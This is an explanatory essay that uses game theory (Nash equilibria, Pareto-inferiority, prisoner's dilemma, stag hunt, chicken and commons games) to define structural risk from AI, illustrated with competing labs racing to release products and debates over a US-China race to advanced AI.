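# Structural AI risk as a game: when well-meaning actors settle into outcomes worse for all of them

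## What structural risk is, and the game theory needed to describe it

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is risk that arises because the technology changes the incentives or environment in which people act, even when nobody intends harm and nothing malfunctions. A typical case is a company that shortens its safety tests because a rival is about to release a competing product. Everyone at the company may want longer tests, and the software may so far work as designed, but the chance of harm has risen. The term comes from research on AI governance, which studies the norms and institutions that guide how people build and use AI. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make the idea exact. On that reading, AI changes how much each choice is worth to the people choosing, and reasonable people then settle into an outcome that all of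 them like less than another they could have had.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, people who wrote about AI risk mostly divided it into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI unethically, and in the clearest cases maliciously, for instance to fake a video of a politician. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) on accidents and Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) on misuse.

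In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article for Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that this division is useful but too narrow. The division draws attention to the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Someone who considers only that step will consider only remedies aimed at it, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. But the causes, and the chances to intervene, usually go back further.

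They explained the difference by asking what would happen if one person had acted differently. In a pure case of misuse or accident, harm would be much less likely if the malicious user had no access or the hasty engineer were more patient. In many other situations, they argued, changing one person's behavior would hardly change the level of risk, much as a steep slope stays dangerous whoever sets off the avalanche.

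Zwetsloot and Dafoe then ask two questions. The first is how AI affects incentives, and whether it could push the people in charge, "even well-intentioned and competent ones", into gambles or sacrifices they would otherwise avoid. Their main example is a state that wants only to defend itself but escalates early in a crisis because it fears AI will help an enemy find its nuclear forces. The second question is how existing incentives affect AI, including in cases that look at first like plain accidents. Before the fatal Uber crash of 2018, for example, engineers under pressure to make the car look good had switched off an emergency brake.

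The phrase about well-intentioned and competent people matters most, because the two older categories would be enough if bad outcomes always required malice or incompetence. It is hard to show from real cases that they don't, since several causes are usually mixed together. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) concedes that the Uber case involved some incompetence as well as bad incentives. With a model, we can assume away malice and mistakes and see whether any pressure toward harm remains.

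Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave no formal model of structural risk and no test for deciding that a harm is *not* structural. A few of the questions they would ask about a new technology come close to game theory: whether it creates trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance, and whether it makes competition appear more winner-take-all. Others, such as whether it causes misunderstanding, are about what rivals know rather than what they stand to gain.

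### A perspective or a class of risks

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure a perspective, to use alongside those of misuse and accident. Later authors often treated it as a third category of risk. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield already used "structural risks" for broad effects on society that do not quite fit narrow definitions of accident and misuse, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) listed misuse, accident and structural risks as kinds of risk. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) combines the two views, calling structural risk a distinct category and adding that most AI risks have structural underpinnings.

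Clarke and Whittlestone objected to the drift. They wrote that structure is first of all a way of looking at any risk, by asking how incentives make people, including competent and well-meaning people, more likely to do something harmful. For example, researchers may release a language model because their careers reward publication, and someone else may then misuse it to flood the internet with false stories. That misuse has a structural cause. They therefore think it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, or how much effort "structural risk" deserves compared with other risks. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger, and how much changing them would reduce it.

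Despite this warning, Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, described the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) as structural, and recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer. Krueger objected to "accident" partly because it seemed to excuse developers who had ignored an obvious danger. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments that the words may have the opposite effect, since people do blame Boeing for its 737 MAX accidents, while "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger accepted the point about rhetoric but still thought "structural" was often the better description.

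Official and corporate lists of AI risks do not agree on what structural risk means. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Dafoe, 2025) names four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and says that they overlap and leave gaps. It also defines structural risk in two different ways. In the overview, it is harm from many interacting people, organisations or systems that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's safety would have prevented. In the chapter on risk areas, it is harm that no human or AI intends and whose cause builds slowly enough to leave time to counteract it. A market crash that many trading programs produce in minutes could meet the first definition but not the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks", and defines the last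 group by wide deployment across society and the economy, without reference to incentives. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) describes the structural risks of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, as mostly theoretical so far, but that claim is hard to assess without knowing which of these meanings applies.

A mathematical definition of structural risk lists conditions that a situation either meets or doesn't. The situations that meet them form a class, even if nobody set out to create one. A formal definition therefore makes structural risk more than a perspective on incentives, which can teach us a lot or a little but isn't true or false of a particular case. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), for example, checks AI development against a list of conditions and concludes that it satisfies them all.

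In a footnote, Clarke and Whittlestone allowed that one could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, provided one says so and accepts a vague boundary. In a later comment, Clarke seemed less keen even on that, because things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often all mixed together, and it is unclear what "mostly incentives" would mean. Defining structural risk by conditions on payoffs avoids the word "mostly", but leaves out whatever payoffs can't represent. Structural risk defined this way can still overlap with accidents and misuse. If competition leads two companies to release untested software and the software then fails, the event is both a structural risk and an accident.

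### Games and equilibria

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a *game* as a situation in which someone can do best only by anticipating what others will do. The people or organisations making the choices are the *players*. A *strategy* is a player's plan for every circumstance in which they might have to act. If each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices, a strategy is just that one choice. A *payoff* is a number representing how much a player values an outcome.

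Suppose two shops on the same street, A and B, must decide whether to open on Sundays. If both stay closed, their customers come on Saturday instead and the owners get a day off, so each gets a payoff of 3. If both open, the same trade spreads over seven days and they pay more in wages, so each gets 2. If only one opens, it takes some of the other's customers and gets 4, while the other gets 1. In each cell below, shop A's payoff comes first.

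| | Shop B closed | Shop B open |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A closed** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Shop A open** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other player. If B closes, A gets 4 by opening and 3 by closing. If B opens, A gets 2 by opening and 1 by closing. Opening is A's best response in both cases, which makes it a *dominant strategy*, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B's position is the same, so both open and each gets 2.

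That outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. An owner who closes while the neighbour stays open drops from 2 to 1. This is the game's only equilibrium, because an owner who is closed always gains by opening, going from 3 to 4 if the neighbour is closed and from 1 to 2 if the neighbour is open. Other games have more than one equilibrium. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two players get 10 each if both pick one option, 1 each if both pick another, and nothing if they fail to match. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium is not enough to predict which will occur.

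An outcome is *Pareto-inferior* when another available outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. Two sensible owners end up with both shops open, which is Pareto-inferior because each would get 3 instead of 2 if both were closed. The other three outcomes are not Pareto-inferior, since switching from any of them to a different outcome leaves at least one owner worse off.

"Worse for none" covers only the players. People who like to shop on Sunday are not players in this game, and they may well be glad that the owners cannot agree to close. Whether a Pareto-inferior equilibrium is bad for society therefore also depends on how it affects people outside the game.

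So far only the order of the numbers has mattered. In the encyclopedia's example, 3, 2 and 1 could be replaced by 7,326, 12.6 and minus one million, because the ranking stays the same. To compare one shop's gain with the other's loss, let the numbers stand for hundreds of pounds a week. Opening then earns the opener 1 and costs the neighbour 2, whatever the neighbour does. The loss of 2 is an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on someone other than the chooser. Joint takings fall from 6 with both closed to 5 with one open and 4 with both open. The relative sizes matter because if opening cost the neighbour only half as much as it earned the opener, both owners would still open, but both would be better off. The AI Safety Book's *Game Theory* groups races to build AI with environmental pollution because in both, each party follows its own incentives and the group arrives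 at a result that it could have improved on without making any member worse off.

An agreement between the owners to stay closed would not hold by itself. Each would expect the other to be closed, and against a closed neighbour opening earns 4 rather than 3. Without some means of enforcement, the promise changes no payoff. Letting one owner decide first does not help either. If A closes, B sees this and opens, leaving A with 1. A can foresee this, and so opens. A law against Sunday trading would work if the fine were large enough that opening was no longer the better choice. The same logic supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's conclusion that many AI risks call for coordinated action rather than better behaviour by single firms, although they did not derive it this way.

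They wrote, however, that changing one agent's behaviour would often leave the *risk* about the same, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can *gain* by changing its behaviour alone. If one of our two owners closes on principle, Sunday trading on the street halves, and that owner is worse off. With two hundred shops, one closure would make no visible difference. A game with two large players can therefore have a bad equilibrium even though either player could substantially reduce the harm by acting alone.

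### What a payoff counts

Game theorists call players like these rational, meaning that each player can rank the outcomes and picks the action that leads to the better-ranked ones, given what others do. The term puts no limit on what a player may care about, though people often misunderstand this. An owner's payoff can include the staff's weekends or the neighbour's livelihood.

The encyclopedia illustrates this with two saints who want nothing for themselves. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogotá, and an aid agency asks each to nominate a city. The agency gives most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and least if each names her own. Whichever city the other names, each saint does more for the children she wants to feed by naming their city. So each names her own, the agency gives the least, and both groups of children get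 less than if each saint had named the other's city.

Goodwill toward the other player solves the problem only if it is strong enough. Suppose again that the numbers in the shops' table are pounds, and that each owner values a pound in the neighbour's till at 25 pence. Each owner then values opening alone at 4.25, both closing at 3.75, both opening at 2.5, and closing alone at 2. The order has not changed, so both owners still open even though they care about each other. At 75 pence, staying closed is best whatever the neighbour does, and the problem is gone. The switch comes at 50 pence, because opening costs the neighbour twice what it earns the opener.

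This gives a precise sense to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remark about well-intentioned decision-makers, since people can mean well and still have payoffs in the harmful order. It also rules out the reply that the players should simply be less selfish. If the payoffs already count everything the players care about, they include concern for others, and adding that concern again changes the game. Whoever models two AI developers therefore has to include each one's fear of causing a catastrophe in the payoffs before judging whether the two are trapped.

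## Stating the definition exactly

A situation is a structural risk from AI, on the game-theoretic reading, if it meets four conditions:

1. No player wants the harm.
2. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium.
3. The outcome is Pareto-inferior.
4. AI caused the change in payoffs that led the players there.

All four have informal counterparts in the article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who also pointed to the "mutual gains" that even competitors could get from cooperating. Their example of technology as a cause was the European railways of 1914, which ran as their builders intended. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered.

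The condition about cause makes the definition narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's perspective, which also considers how existing incentives affect AI. For instance, Uber's engineers worked in a division that a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing. People in any division at risk of closure might cut corners, whether or not AI had changed anyone's payoffs. But the definition can also cover harms that don't directly involve an AI system. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that AI might make it easier to coordinate work inside large companies, which would give them an advantage and lead to more monopolies.

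### The two-lab game

Two AI labs each choose to be careful, finishing their safety tests before they release a product, or fast, releasing it as soon as it works. "Before AI" means the time before AI can do enough valuable work for a lead in it to matter much. The payoffs already include each lab's fear of causing a disaster.

| A lab's payoff when | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| both are careful (R) | 3 | 3 |
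| it alone is fast (T) | 2.5 | 4 |
| it alone is careful (S) | 0 | 0 |
| both are fast (P) | 2 | 2 |

Before AI, a lab with a careful rival gets 3 by being careful and 2.5 by being fast, so both labs being careful is an equilibrium. Both being fast is also an equilibrium, because a lab that is careful while its rival is fast gets 0 rather than 2. But two labs that start out careful, and expect each other to stay that way, have no reason to change.

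Then AI improves, and a lab that releases first can take most of a much larger market, so T rises from 2.5 to 4. A lab now gains 1 by being fast if its rival is careful and, as before, 2 if its rival is fast. The labs are no greedier and no less competent than they were, but the only equilibrium is now for both to be fast. That gives them 2 each, although they would still get 3 each if both were careful.

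The careful equilibrium survives unless T passes R, so it holds when T is 2.9 but not when T is 3.1. AI could also end it by making care more expensive, for example if R fell to 2.3 while T stayed at 2.5. Whether being first is profitable enough for T to pass R is an empirical question. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggest it might be, because customers face switching costs and the first company gets its pick of scarce data, hardware and researchers. They also cite work arguing that latecomers often do better, partly because they can use the leader's research. Where that is true, T may never pass R.

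In this example the bad equilibrium already existed before AI, and AI removed the good one. The condition about cause should therefore require only that the labs would have stayed careful under the old payoffs, not that the bad outcome was impossible before AI. If both labs were already fast, AI leaves their payoffs at 2. It still makes their position worse in one respect, because a promise to be careful would once have held by itself and now needs enforcement.

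AI doesn't have to be the only cause, either. Suppose AI raises T by 0.4 and a tax break for new products raises it by another 0.4. Neither increase alone takes T past 3, but together they bring it to 3.3. The labs would have stayed careful without AI, so the condition holds. They would also have stayed careful without the tax break.

### Other attempts at a definition

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of structural risk. Kilian uses the term for the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within society, including incentives, chains of events and inequalities of power. He notes that research on these dynamics remains limited. The first of Shah and colleagues' two definitions comes closer to a test, but the two-lab game might fail it, as the two shops do, because one player acting alone could do a lot to reduce the harm.

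Askell, Brundage and Hadfield defined a collective action problem as one in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in their own interest not to. They did not formally define structural risk. They adapted their definition from the social theorist Jon Elster, who had required that each person do better by not cooperating "regardless of what others do", and changed those words to "given what we expect others will do". Elster's wording requires being fast to be a dominant strategy, whereas under theirs it is enough that each lab expects the other to be fast. Even the game before AI would therefore count if the labs had come to expect the worst of each other.

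*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, also starts from the idea that well-intentioned and competent agents can produce a disaster together. It matches known AI risks to the possible games with two players and two choices each. The paper criticizes earlier work for concentrating on conflict and neglecting cases where players fail to coordinate. A definition that required dominant strategies would leave out those cases too.

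The most explicit list of conditions is in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper that Ali Dasdan released in December 2025. Dasdan calls a situation a structural tragedy if it meets five:

- There are at least two independent decision-makers, and nobody controls them all.
- Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and whoever seeks an advantage hurts the others.
- Seeking an advantage pays more whatever the others do.
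- Everyone prefers universal restraint to universal advantage-seeking.
- Something prevents enforcement, such as the lack of a central authority or the impossibility of checking what others do.

The paper's main theorem assumes the first two. It then states that universal advantage-seeking is the only equilibrium, worse for everyone and lasting, *if and only if* the other three hold. The "if" half is straightforward, because players who always do better by being fast will all be fast. The "only if" half is wrong. Suppose AI raises T to 4 for lab A but leaves it at 2.5 for lab B, perhaps because only A has the customers to exploit a lead. A is now fast whatever B does. B would be careful if A were, but against a fast rival B gets 2 by being fast and 0 by being careful. Both fast is again the only equilibrium, and both labs would again prefer 3 each, even though being fast is always better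 only for A. In the proof, Dasdan argues only that dropping the dominance condition "creates the possibility" of other equilibria, but this example has none.

Dasdan tests the list on ten cases, from overgrazed pastures to ice-hockey players who don't wear helmets, and finds that all ten meet every condition. Dasdan counts bank runs among them because a depositor gains by withdrawing "if others might withdraw". But a depositor who is sure that the others will leave their money in does better to leave it in too, so whether withdrawing is best depends on what the others do. If the definition requires only an equilibrium, both bank runs and the lopsided lab game can qualify.

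I would also keep Dasdan's condition about enforcement separate from the definition, since it explains why a trap lasts rather than what makes it a trap. Two labs can be trapped even if a new law could free them. Dasdan's conditions don't cover what the players want or what changed their payoffs, so they describe a wider class of problems than structural risk from AI.

### Worse than what?

An outcome is Pareto-inferior relative to other outcomes available at the same time. When people call a technology harmful, they often compare life with it to life before it. In the two-lab game, both comparisons give the same result. The labs each get 2 when both are fast, but would each get 3 if both were careful, as they did before AI.

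Suppose the technology makes both labs richer whatever they do, so that every payoff after AI rises by 2. The labs now get 5 each if both are careful and 4 each if both are fast. If only one is fast, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the best responses, so both labs being fast is still the only equilibrium. Each lab gets less there than the 5 it would get if both were careful, but more than the 3 it got before AI.

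Someone deciding whether to have AI at all, with no way to make the labs careful, would compare 4 with 3 and choose to have it, while a regulator would compare 4 with 5. A definition of risk needs the second comparison, because a danger still exists when benefits outweigh it. Suppose that when both labs are fast, each earns 7 and expects to lose 3 through accidents, and that when both are careful, each earns 5.5 and expects to lose 0.5. Comparing the fast outcome with the past would show only that the labs are better off, and would leave out that each expects to lose 3, of which 2.5 could have been avoided if both had been careful.

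The comparison with available outcomes also covers cases where nothing dangerous happens. Two labs that spend too much on advertising may be in a Pareto-inferior equilibrium, but hardly anyone would call that a risk. Dasdan argues that even setting aside the danger of catastrophe, AI companies would waste money on duplicated research and bidding wars for staff, and counts this as a milder form of the same tragedy. A definition of risk has to require that the shortfall include some damage, which we can't determine from the payoffs alone.

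AI can also make everyone worse off without trapping them. Suppose T stays at 2.5 but AI drives up the price of electricity, which lowers each lab's payoff by 1 whatever the lab does. Two careful labs now get 2 instead of 3. They are worse off than before AI, but no outcome open to them is better, so their outcome is not Pareto-inferior.

That would change if the labs could agree to do without AI, because the old payoff of 3 would be available again. In the comments on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger argued that people could agree never to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks), and that this would be easier to agree on than waiting until it is safe. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, replied that delaying it for some time might be feasible but delaying it forever did not seem so. Which outcomes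 are Pareto-inferior depends partly on who is right.

The payoffs in the definition have to be what each lab can expect when it chooses, not what it ends up with. Suppose the 2 that each lab gets when both are fast is an average. The winner gets 7, the loser gets minus 3, and each lab is equally likely to win. The winner won't wish afterward that both had been careful, so if we judged by results, this race would not be Pareto-inferior.

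Even then, a lab with a long lead may not be in a trap. With these numbers, a lab whose chance of winning is above 60 percent expects more than 3 from the race, so it no longer prefers that both be careful. Dasdan answers that a catastrophe would strike the winner too, that leads may not last, and that nobody can be sure of winning. As evidence for the last point, Dasdan cites DeepSeek, the Chinese company that matched the leading reasoning models in early 2025 with far more efficient training. These are good reasons to doubt that the winner's payoff is 7, but a lab with a long lead could still be an exception. Dasdan concedes that the argument depends on the danger being large and on the labs taking it into account.

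### Who counts as a player

Suppose next that each lab gets 4 if both are fast and 3 if both are careful. The public loses 5 if both are fast and nothing if both are careful. Total welfare is 6 when both labs are careful and only 3 when both are fast. But even if the public counts as a player, both labs being fast is not Pareto-inferior to both being careful, because switching would lower each lab's payoff by 1.

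*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through institutions that change their payoffs, defines the social optimum as the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs. By that standard, the outcome where both labs go fast is a failure. But the labs have the outcome they want and other people bear the harm, so the labs are not trapped. The difference matters for policy because these labs have a reason to lobby against a rule that makes both careful, while labs in the original two-lab game have a reason to ask for one.

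The list of players matters more once the public can bargain. Suppose a government, acting for the public, can pay each lab 1.5 to be careful. Each lab then gets 4.5 instead of 4, and the public loses 3 instead of 5. Everyone is better off than when both labs are fast, so that outcome is now Pareto-inferior. Many people would object to paying companies not to endanger them, but who owes what to whom doesn't affect a Pareto comparison.

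The labs' own concern for the public can have a similar effect. If a lab gives a loss to the public more than a fifth of the weight it gives an equal loss of its own, both being fast is worth less than 3 to it, and it prefers that both be careful. If it would still gain by being fast whatever its rival does, it is in a trap. The definition can therefore cover better-intentioned labs while excluding labs in the same market that care nothing for outsiders.

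Outsiders may also benefit from an outcome that is worse for all the players, as Sunday shoppers do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out that a price war is a collective action problem for companies but mostly good for their customers, and that antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from escaping such problems by fixing prices. They count a safety race as harmful to both society and the companies if it leaves safety below both the level that is best for society and the level the companies would prefer. The labs that get 4 each while harming the public meet only the first condition, and companies in a price war meet only the second.

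The same issue arises in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models three competing labs. Gan compares racing with following a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, and notes that this rule is not the best one for society because it leaves out benefits to customers and losses to outsiders. Counting the losses would favour a slower pace than the labs would choose together, while counting the benefits might favour a faster one. A claim that an outcome is Pareto-inferior should therefore always list the players.

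### Rivalry, recklessness and negligence

One way to tell whether a player wants the harm is to imagine that it doesn't happen and everything else stays the same. A saboteur who had hoped for a blackout would be disappointed, but a lab that had released an untested product would be relieved.

Rivalry is harder to classify. A lab that takes a competitor's customers usually wants the customers, and the competitor's loss is a side effect. But suppose each lab also dislikes the other's success and subtracts some fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. If the fraction is one, each lab cares only about the gap between their payoffs. Any gain for one is then an equal loss for the other, so no outcome is Pareto-inferior to another.

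With a smaller fraction, both labs still prefer both careful to both fast, but rivalry may be enough to make them race even without AI. In the game before AI, being fast alone is worth 2.5 to a lab, because its rival gets 0 and so nothing is subtracted. Both careful is worth 3 minus three times the fraction. If the fraction is more than one sixth, a lab does better by being fast when its rival is careful. Such labs would have raced anyway, so AI did not cause the outcome, even though neither lab wanted an accident.

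Krueger objected to the word "accident" on the grounds that "a known side-effect is not an accident," and predicted "irresponsible, reckless, negligent deployment" of AI. In Krueger's view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit. It is unclear whether a definition built around well-meaning players should cover such people.

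Several replies were about what the words mean. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, said that "accident" suggested to him a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", as in an industrial accident. Seb Farquhar thought this was compatible with Krueger's view that the most likely disasters are negligent but unintended, and so fall between accident and misuse. Byrnes wanted to call any outcome an accident if the AI did something its designers never wanted, however negligent they had been. But he agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. In his example, two countries each tell an AI to win a war, both AIs do what their generals want, and everyone dies in the crossfire.

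Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI risk, preferred to ask whether the developers intended the bad result. He also warned against talk of "recklessness", because researchers who don't feel reckless at work will assume it describes someone else. Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could have predicted it.

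Lawyers have names for the cases between intended harm and accident. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five grades: intent, oblique intent (the person knows harm will be a side effect), recklessness (the person knows there is a chance of harm), negligence (the person should have known of that chance) and accident (nobody could have expected the person to know of it). *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, likewise separates "willfully accepted side effects" from intentional weaponization.

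Of the five grades, only intent in the plain sense conflicts with the condition that no player wants the harm. A lab is reckless if it knows its product may fail, counts the expected damage in its payoff and releases the product anyway, but it is still an ordinary player in the two-lab game. Negligence is less straightforward because a negligent lab leaves a danger it should have known about out of its payoffs, so its choice may be best only according to those mistaken payoffs.

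"Non-malicious" therefore covers much conduct that deserves blame. A lab is trapped, rather than simply selfish, if it would make both labs careful when given the choice for both. In the two-lab game after AI, each lab would do so because it would get 3 instead of 2. The labs that get 4 each while the public loses 5 would not. Krueger's somewhat selfish people could be in either position. If their personal benefit comes from getting ahead of others, it disappears when everyone takes the same risk, so they may all prefer a rule against taking it. But a rule would take away something they value if they would keep the benefit even when everyone took the risk, and they might then oppose it.

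## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or commons: which game AI creates

After AI, the two-lab game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both betray. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, where T is for betraying a suspect who keeps quiet, R is for both keeping quiet, P is for both betraying, and S is for keeping quiet while the other betrays.

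Before AI, the game is a *stag hunt*. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together. Each will wait for the stag if the other does, but a hunter who expects the other to leave does better to chase a hare. The payoff when both hunt the stag (R) is the highest, and the payoff when both chase hares (P) is higher than the payoff for hunting the stag alone (S).

AI turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma by raising the temptation payoff, T, from 2.5 to 4. It can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by making haste more dangerous.

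### How danger changes the game

Suppose AI becomes more dangerous than the labs' payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 reflect, and that a disaster would hurt both labs whoever caused it. Let *a* be each lab's extra expected loss if only one lab is fast, and *b* the extra expected loss if both are. T falls to 4 − *a*, S to −*a* and P to 2 − *b*, while R stays at 3.

If its rival is careful, a lab gains 1 by being fast but loses *a* through its own haste. If its rival is fast, the lab gains 2 by being fast too, and its haste adds only *b* − *a* to its loss, because it faces the loss *a* anyway. Which game the labs are playing depends on whether the gain exceeds the added loss in each case.

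| | b − a is below 2 | b − a is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a is below 1** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **a is above 1** | Stag hunt | Harmony |

If one fast lab is enough to create all the danger, *b* equals *a*, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when *a* passes 1. If each fast lab adds the same danger, *b* is twice *a*, and the game is a stag hunt when *a* is between 1 and 2. Above 2 it is *harmony*, in which being careful is best whatever the rival does. If the danger arises only when both labs are fast, perhaps because two untested systems interact badly, *a* is zero, and the game becomes chicken when *b* passes 2.

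*Chicken* takes its name from two drivers who head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The order is T > R > S > P. Suppose a careful lab has enough loyal customers to earn 1 while its rival is fast, and two fast labs would probably cause a disaster, so that T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = −10. Each lab's best response is the opposite of what the other does. The game has two equilibria in which the labs choose with certainty, each with one lab fast and the other careful. Neither is Pareto-inferior. Switching to both careful would raise one lab from 1 to 3 but lower the other from 4 to 3.

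The danger in chicken is that each lab expects the other to back down. Game theorists represent this with a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. If the rival is careful with probability q, being careful has an expected value of 3q + (1 − q) and being fast has an expected value of 4q − 10(1 − q). These are equal when q is 11/12, so each lab is fast one time in 12, and both are fast one time in 144. Each lab can expect about 2.83, slightly less than the 3 it would get if both were careful. The mixed equilibrium is therefore Pareto-inferior, although the other two equilibria, in which one lab is fast and the other careful, are not. An analyst who considered only definite choices would miss this structural risk.

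Another possible game is *deadlock* (T > P > R > S), in which both labs are fast and neither regrets it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs in this order (2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6) for each round of a race. Two players who are always unsafe earn 68 over the whole race, against 59 for two who are always safe, but the unsafe pair also risk losing everything. Once that risk is above about 13 percent, they do worse on average than the safe pair, so the whole race is a dilemma even though each round looks like a deadlock.

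Different uses of AI may therefore create different games. *GT-HarmBench* matches races for more capable AI to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Those labels are a reasonable starting point, but a race can become a different game when the danger grows.

### More than two developers

With many developers, the game may be a *commons problem*, in which each player gains from an act that harms all of them. Suppose each of n developers gains 3 by going fast, but each fast developer lowers everyone's payoff by 1, including its own, perhaps by raising the chance of an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry. If k of the others are fast, a developer gets −k by being careful and 2 − k by being fast. Going fast is better by 2 whatever the others do, so it is the dominant strategy. When all are fast, each gets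 3 − n. With five developers that is −2, although each would get 0 if all were careful.

With only two developers, each would get 1 when both are fast, so the game is a deadlock rather than a trap. With three, they would break even, and with four, everyone would be worse off than if all were careful. AI could therefore create a structural risk just by letting more companies into a market, even if speed became no more tempting to each one.

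An agreement can help even if not everyone joins. If four of the five developers are careful, each gets −1 instead of −2. But the fifth gets 2 and has no incentive to join, and any of the four could get 1 by leaving.

How many developers count as players is partly a matter of judgment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026) model only two states, because so few have the necessary computing power and talent. They expect adding players would make a stable pause less likely.

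### The dispute over the race to advanced AI

Much of the argument about the race to AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) is about which game the race is. The players are usually the United States and China. People who favour racing say that each would like both to slow down, but that each does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

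Two papers from RAND, an American policy research organisation, start from that game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries in which exactly one develops AGI. The winner receives a payoff of A and the loser receives B. Two countries that choose the same speed are equally likely to win, but a cautious country facing a fast one wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country is fast, both bear an expected loss of c. Against a cautious rival, switching from cautious to fast therefore changes a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

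Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter. Speed is then worth 2. If c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if c is 3, it is a stag hunt. The model allows both games, despite the paper's title. It rules out chicken and harmony by assuming that one fast country causes as much danger as two, so a country facing a fast rival loses nothing by speeding up. The paper acknowledges that dropping this assumption could change the game.

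*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the two countries sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first makes matters worse. But when Root adds existential risks that build up over time, cooperation becomes possible. Both RAND papers thus agree with their critics that enough shared danger can change the game. The size of the danger and how it compares with the prize remain in dispute.

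### What the winner gains

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs of the two-lab game after AI and change three of them. They lower P from 2 to 1 because racing makes catastrophe more likely. They lower T from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They raise R from 3 to 5 because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. The resulting game is a stag hunt.

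Only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter, so each argument can be judged by how it changes that order. Lowering P to 1 leaves a prisoner's dilemma, because P is still higher than S. With T at 3, a country loses nothing by racing against a restrained rival and gains 1 by racing against a fast one, so racing is still never the worse choice. Restraint becomes strictly better against a restrained rival only when R rises to 5, and that step relies on benefits from arrangements that the countries have yet to make. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached a stag hunt sooner by counting the risk that a country takes when it races alone, because that risk lowers T as well as P.

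Their doubts about a decisive advantage are more persuasive. A country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, which could close the gap by stealing its models, copying its methods or sabotaging its data centres. Rendall and colleagues report a related dispute about nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence. If Fearon is right, A is closer to B and speed is worth less.

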